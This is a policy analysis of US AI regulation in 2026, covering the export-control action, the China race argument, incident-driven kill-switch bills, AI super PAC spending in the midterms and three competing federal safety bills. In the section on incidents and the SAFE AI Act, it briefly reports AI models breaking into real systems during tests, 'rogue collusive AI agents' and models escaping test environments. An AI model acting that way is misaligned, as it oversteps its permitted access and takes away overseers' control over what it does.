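The simplest explanation for the June action is that officials had learned what the new models could do. But earlier in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had also argued over the safety guardrails on the company's models, and when talks failed, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, The Hill reported. The government's request to OpenAI suggests that this dispute wasn't the only reason for the June action. Still, officials forced Anthropic to act and only asked OpenAI, and we can't tell from the dates whether that difference came from the models or from the companies' relations with the White House.

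National security works as a third frame because it lets an official present a restriction as an exception for a dangerous case. The official doesn't have to claim that the restriction leaves innovation unharmed, or admit that safety rules in general are worth some lost innovation. This may be how the same administration could reject licensing and stop a release in the same month.

In Chong and Druckman's terms, the frame gives security more weight, but it doesn't determine which policy people will think improves it. Someone who worries that China will take the lead has a reason to release models faster, while someone who worries that criminals or foreign agents will use a model to attack hospitals and power stations has a reason to hold it back. Mythos may have moved some officials from the first worry to the second without making them care less about innovation.

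The legal power may have mattered more than the national security argument. Export controls already existed, so the Commerce Department needed no new law. Persuading one department is much easier than persuading two chambers of Congress and a president. But the restriction is fragile, because the department can lift it as quickly as it imposed it. The national security framing also covers only some harms, and offers little to someone rejected by a biased hiring system.

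### The race with China

National security was first used as an argument against rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". When OpenAI commented on plans for the AI Action Plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the race as a reason to grant its requests, including looser copyright limits on training data.

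This is good evidence that companies used the argument to resist rules, but weaker evidence that it worked. Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing SB 1047. Transformer is also not neutral, since its main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks.

Transformer accepts that many people's concern about China is sincere. As evidence of this, the same concern has also led to rules that companies dislike. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly out of fear that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Nvidia, which sells such chips, has called export controls "misguided". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls, and his company has also funded campaigns for safety rules. People who fear China's progress can therefore still support stricter regulation at home.

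People who sincerely make the argument could still be wrong. China's main AI strategy focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy and doesn't mention AGI, although the country's latest five-year plan says it will explore ways to develop AGI. A country could also gain a military advantage from AI without aiming for AGI, so the strategy doesn't remove the concern.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a more direct reply in *How to pace the US frontier*. They accept that the race matters but argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train their models partly on the output of American models, a practice called distillation, and they could steal American models and methods. If American models were less capable, there would be less to copy. The argument is plausible for a short slowdown, but a longer one would give Chinese developers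 more chance to close the gap through their own work.

### Incidents and the bills that followed

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 quickly led to a bill. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 23 July 2026) reported that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. More disclosures followed, including *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), in which Anthropic described four cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests.

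Politicians and campaigners cited these events. Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Three days later, a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and opposed replacing strong state laws with a weak federal one. It praised American labs as "global leaders in innovation" but said they couldn't be trusted to set the rules that protect the public. The coalition therefore avoided both frames by treating the companies' success as irrelevant to who should write the rules.

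Other supporters still used the compatibility frame after the incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down. Lieu's office promoted it with a quotation from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Beall predicted that companies with good controls would release products sooner and win more customers. An accident may have created demand for this kind of bill, while the frame gave people who cared more about growth a reason to vote for it.

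But the incidents didn't produce a law. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senator John Kennedy had a kill switch bill, Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators expected none of it to advance, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

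### What the campaign money bought

The November midterms were the first general election in which AI groups spent heavily. Much of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't donate to candidates' campaigns. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that favour stricter rules or attack the industry's power spent $44.4 million.

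The main industry network, Leading the Future, got $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It argues that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and it wants one federal law to preempt state laws. The main safety network, Public First, relied on money from Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm.

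Leading the Future lost the three competitive races that Gage lists. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Public First's own results suggest that the candidates' party mattered more than its money or message. Gage names nine candidates it backed. All four Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who won a seat in the House, and four of the five Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Public First backed the Republican and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won.

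Two groups that attack AI companies' political influence, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, did even better. All ten candidates they targeted lost, or 11 if Senator Jon Husted, whom both groups targeted, is counted twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

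Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and governors' races, with spending of about $60 million by some estimates, compared with only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The ads most often linked the industry and its data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, so the campaign wasn't mainly about whether safety slows innovation. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the big technology companies, argues that so many campaigns wouldn't have paid for such ads without testing them first. The ads are evidence of what candidates thought would win votes, but not necessarily of what did.

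Voters were clearest about data centres, which they opposed in 40 of 41 local measures. But a voter who opposes a local data centre may have no view on how companies should test their models. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, nevertheless thinks that AI decided few votes outside local contests. Both can be true, because voters who care about AI may still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

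The money may have had more effect on politicians than on voters. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs after these losses. Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that those groups had begun to change tactics before the vote in response to a backlash in both parties. By early December Brockman had joined OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in calling for standards to keep people in control of advanced AI.

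Campaign spending also doesn't include lobbying over a bill's wording, where what a company asks for can differ from its public position. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the main House bill at the time and warned that it could prevent stronger regulation later. Anthropic had paid for campaigns in favour of safety rules, but it was promoting milder rules than some legislators already supported. This fits the view that interests shape the content of laws, whichever frame a company prefers.

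### Three bills on the table

That House bill, the FRONTIER Act, shows how much changed in six months. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

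The pair turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. Rep. Obernolte's office presented safety and innovation as compatible in its press release, saying the bill would require independent assessments of companies with large research budgets while leaving smaller innovators free to build. One supporter also praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to separate state rules.

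By 4 December Trahan had revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and two rival bills had appeared. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
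| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developers need approval for every advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the government can block them |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | Regulator may require them |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

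None of these bills is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest, with no binding federal safety standards. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the MONITOR Act would introduce licensing, which OpenAI openly supported a few years ago, before the federal government turned against state rules for frontier models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to other people.

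The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in limiting the speed of AI development. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The centre could also limit development inputs, such as computing power, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors with little human involvement.

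The compatibility frame would tend to exclude a power to limit the growth of capabilities, because the purpose of such a limit is to slow one kind of innovation. Supporters could still say that it would not affect start-ups or useful products.

The sponsors still use the innovation versus safety frame. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs pointed to models that "break out of test environments", while Beyer hoped for "an age of responsible AI innovation". Maloy stressed clear rules for companies and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. None of the three mentioned limits on capability growth, perhaps because they expected that provision to be harder to defend than the rest.

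Passing one of these bills would require more than a Democratic majority. If the party ends up with 56 Senate seats, as Hashim thought possible on the day after the election, it would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators. Passage would therefore depend on moderately conservative senators and on Trump, who has both attacked state AI laws and restricted a company's models.

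The SAFE AI Act could still be changed after it passed. The Commerce Department would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most of the act's other measures would start 18 months after enactment, which would be September 2028 if it became law in March 2027. Colorado and the EU both changed their AI laws during a similar gap, just before companies had to comply.

### What the order of events can separate

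The export-control action came before the summer's incidents and the midterms, so neither can have caused it directly. Officials might have anticipated voters' anger, which was already visible in disputes over data centres, but Mythos and the quarrel with Anthropic are more obvious possible causes. Both came before the action, so the timing doesn't indicate which is the more likely cause.

There is stronger evidence that the incidents caused the bills that followed. The first kill switch bill appeared within days of the Hugging Face attack, and its supporters cited the attack as the reason. Sponsors may have had similar ideas ready, as Trahan and Obernolte did, but the attack probably affected when they acted and what they proposed. The Senate's inaction in September shows that a shocking event can put a strict rule on the agenda without getting it a vote.

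The removal of preemption from the House bill is harder to explain because it followed the incidents, the election and the loss of the bill's Republican co-sponsor. Any of these could account for it, and Trahan may have had less reason to offer the industry a concession once her party had won the House. The compatibility frame doesn't explain the change well, because sponsors used it both for a bill that overrode state laws and for a later one that didn't. The frame could still determine how much of a strict bill survives.

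Congress may provide a better test in 2027. Limiting capability growth and imposing liability for unintended harm could both cost developers a lot, but only the limits are designed to slow them down. If company pressure alone decides what survives, we would expect legislators to weaken whichever provision companies fight hardest. If they remove the growth limits, citing innovation, but keep a liability rule that companies opposed just as strongly, that would be better evidence that the innovation framing itself had narrowed the law.
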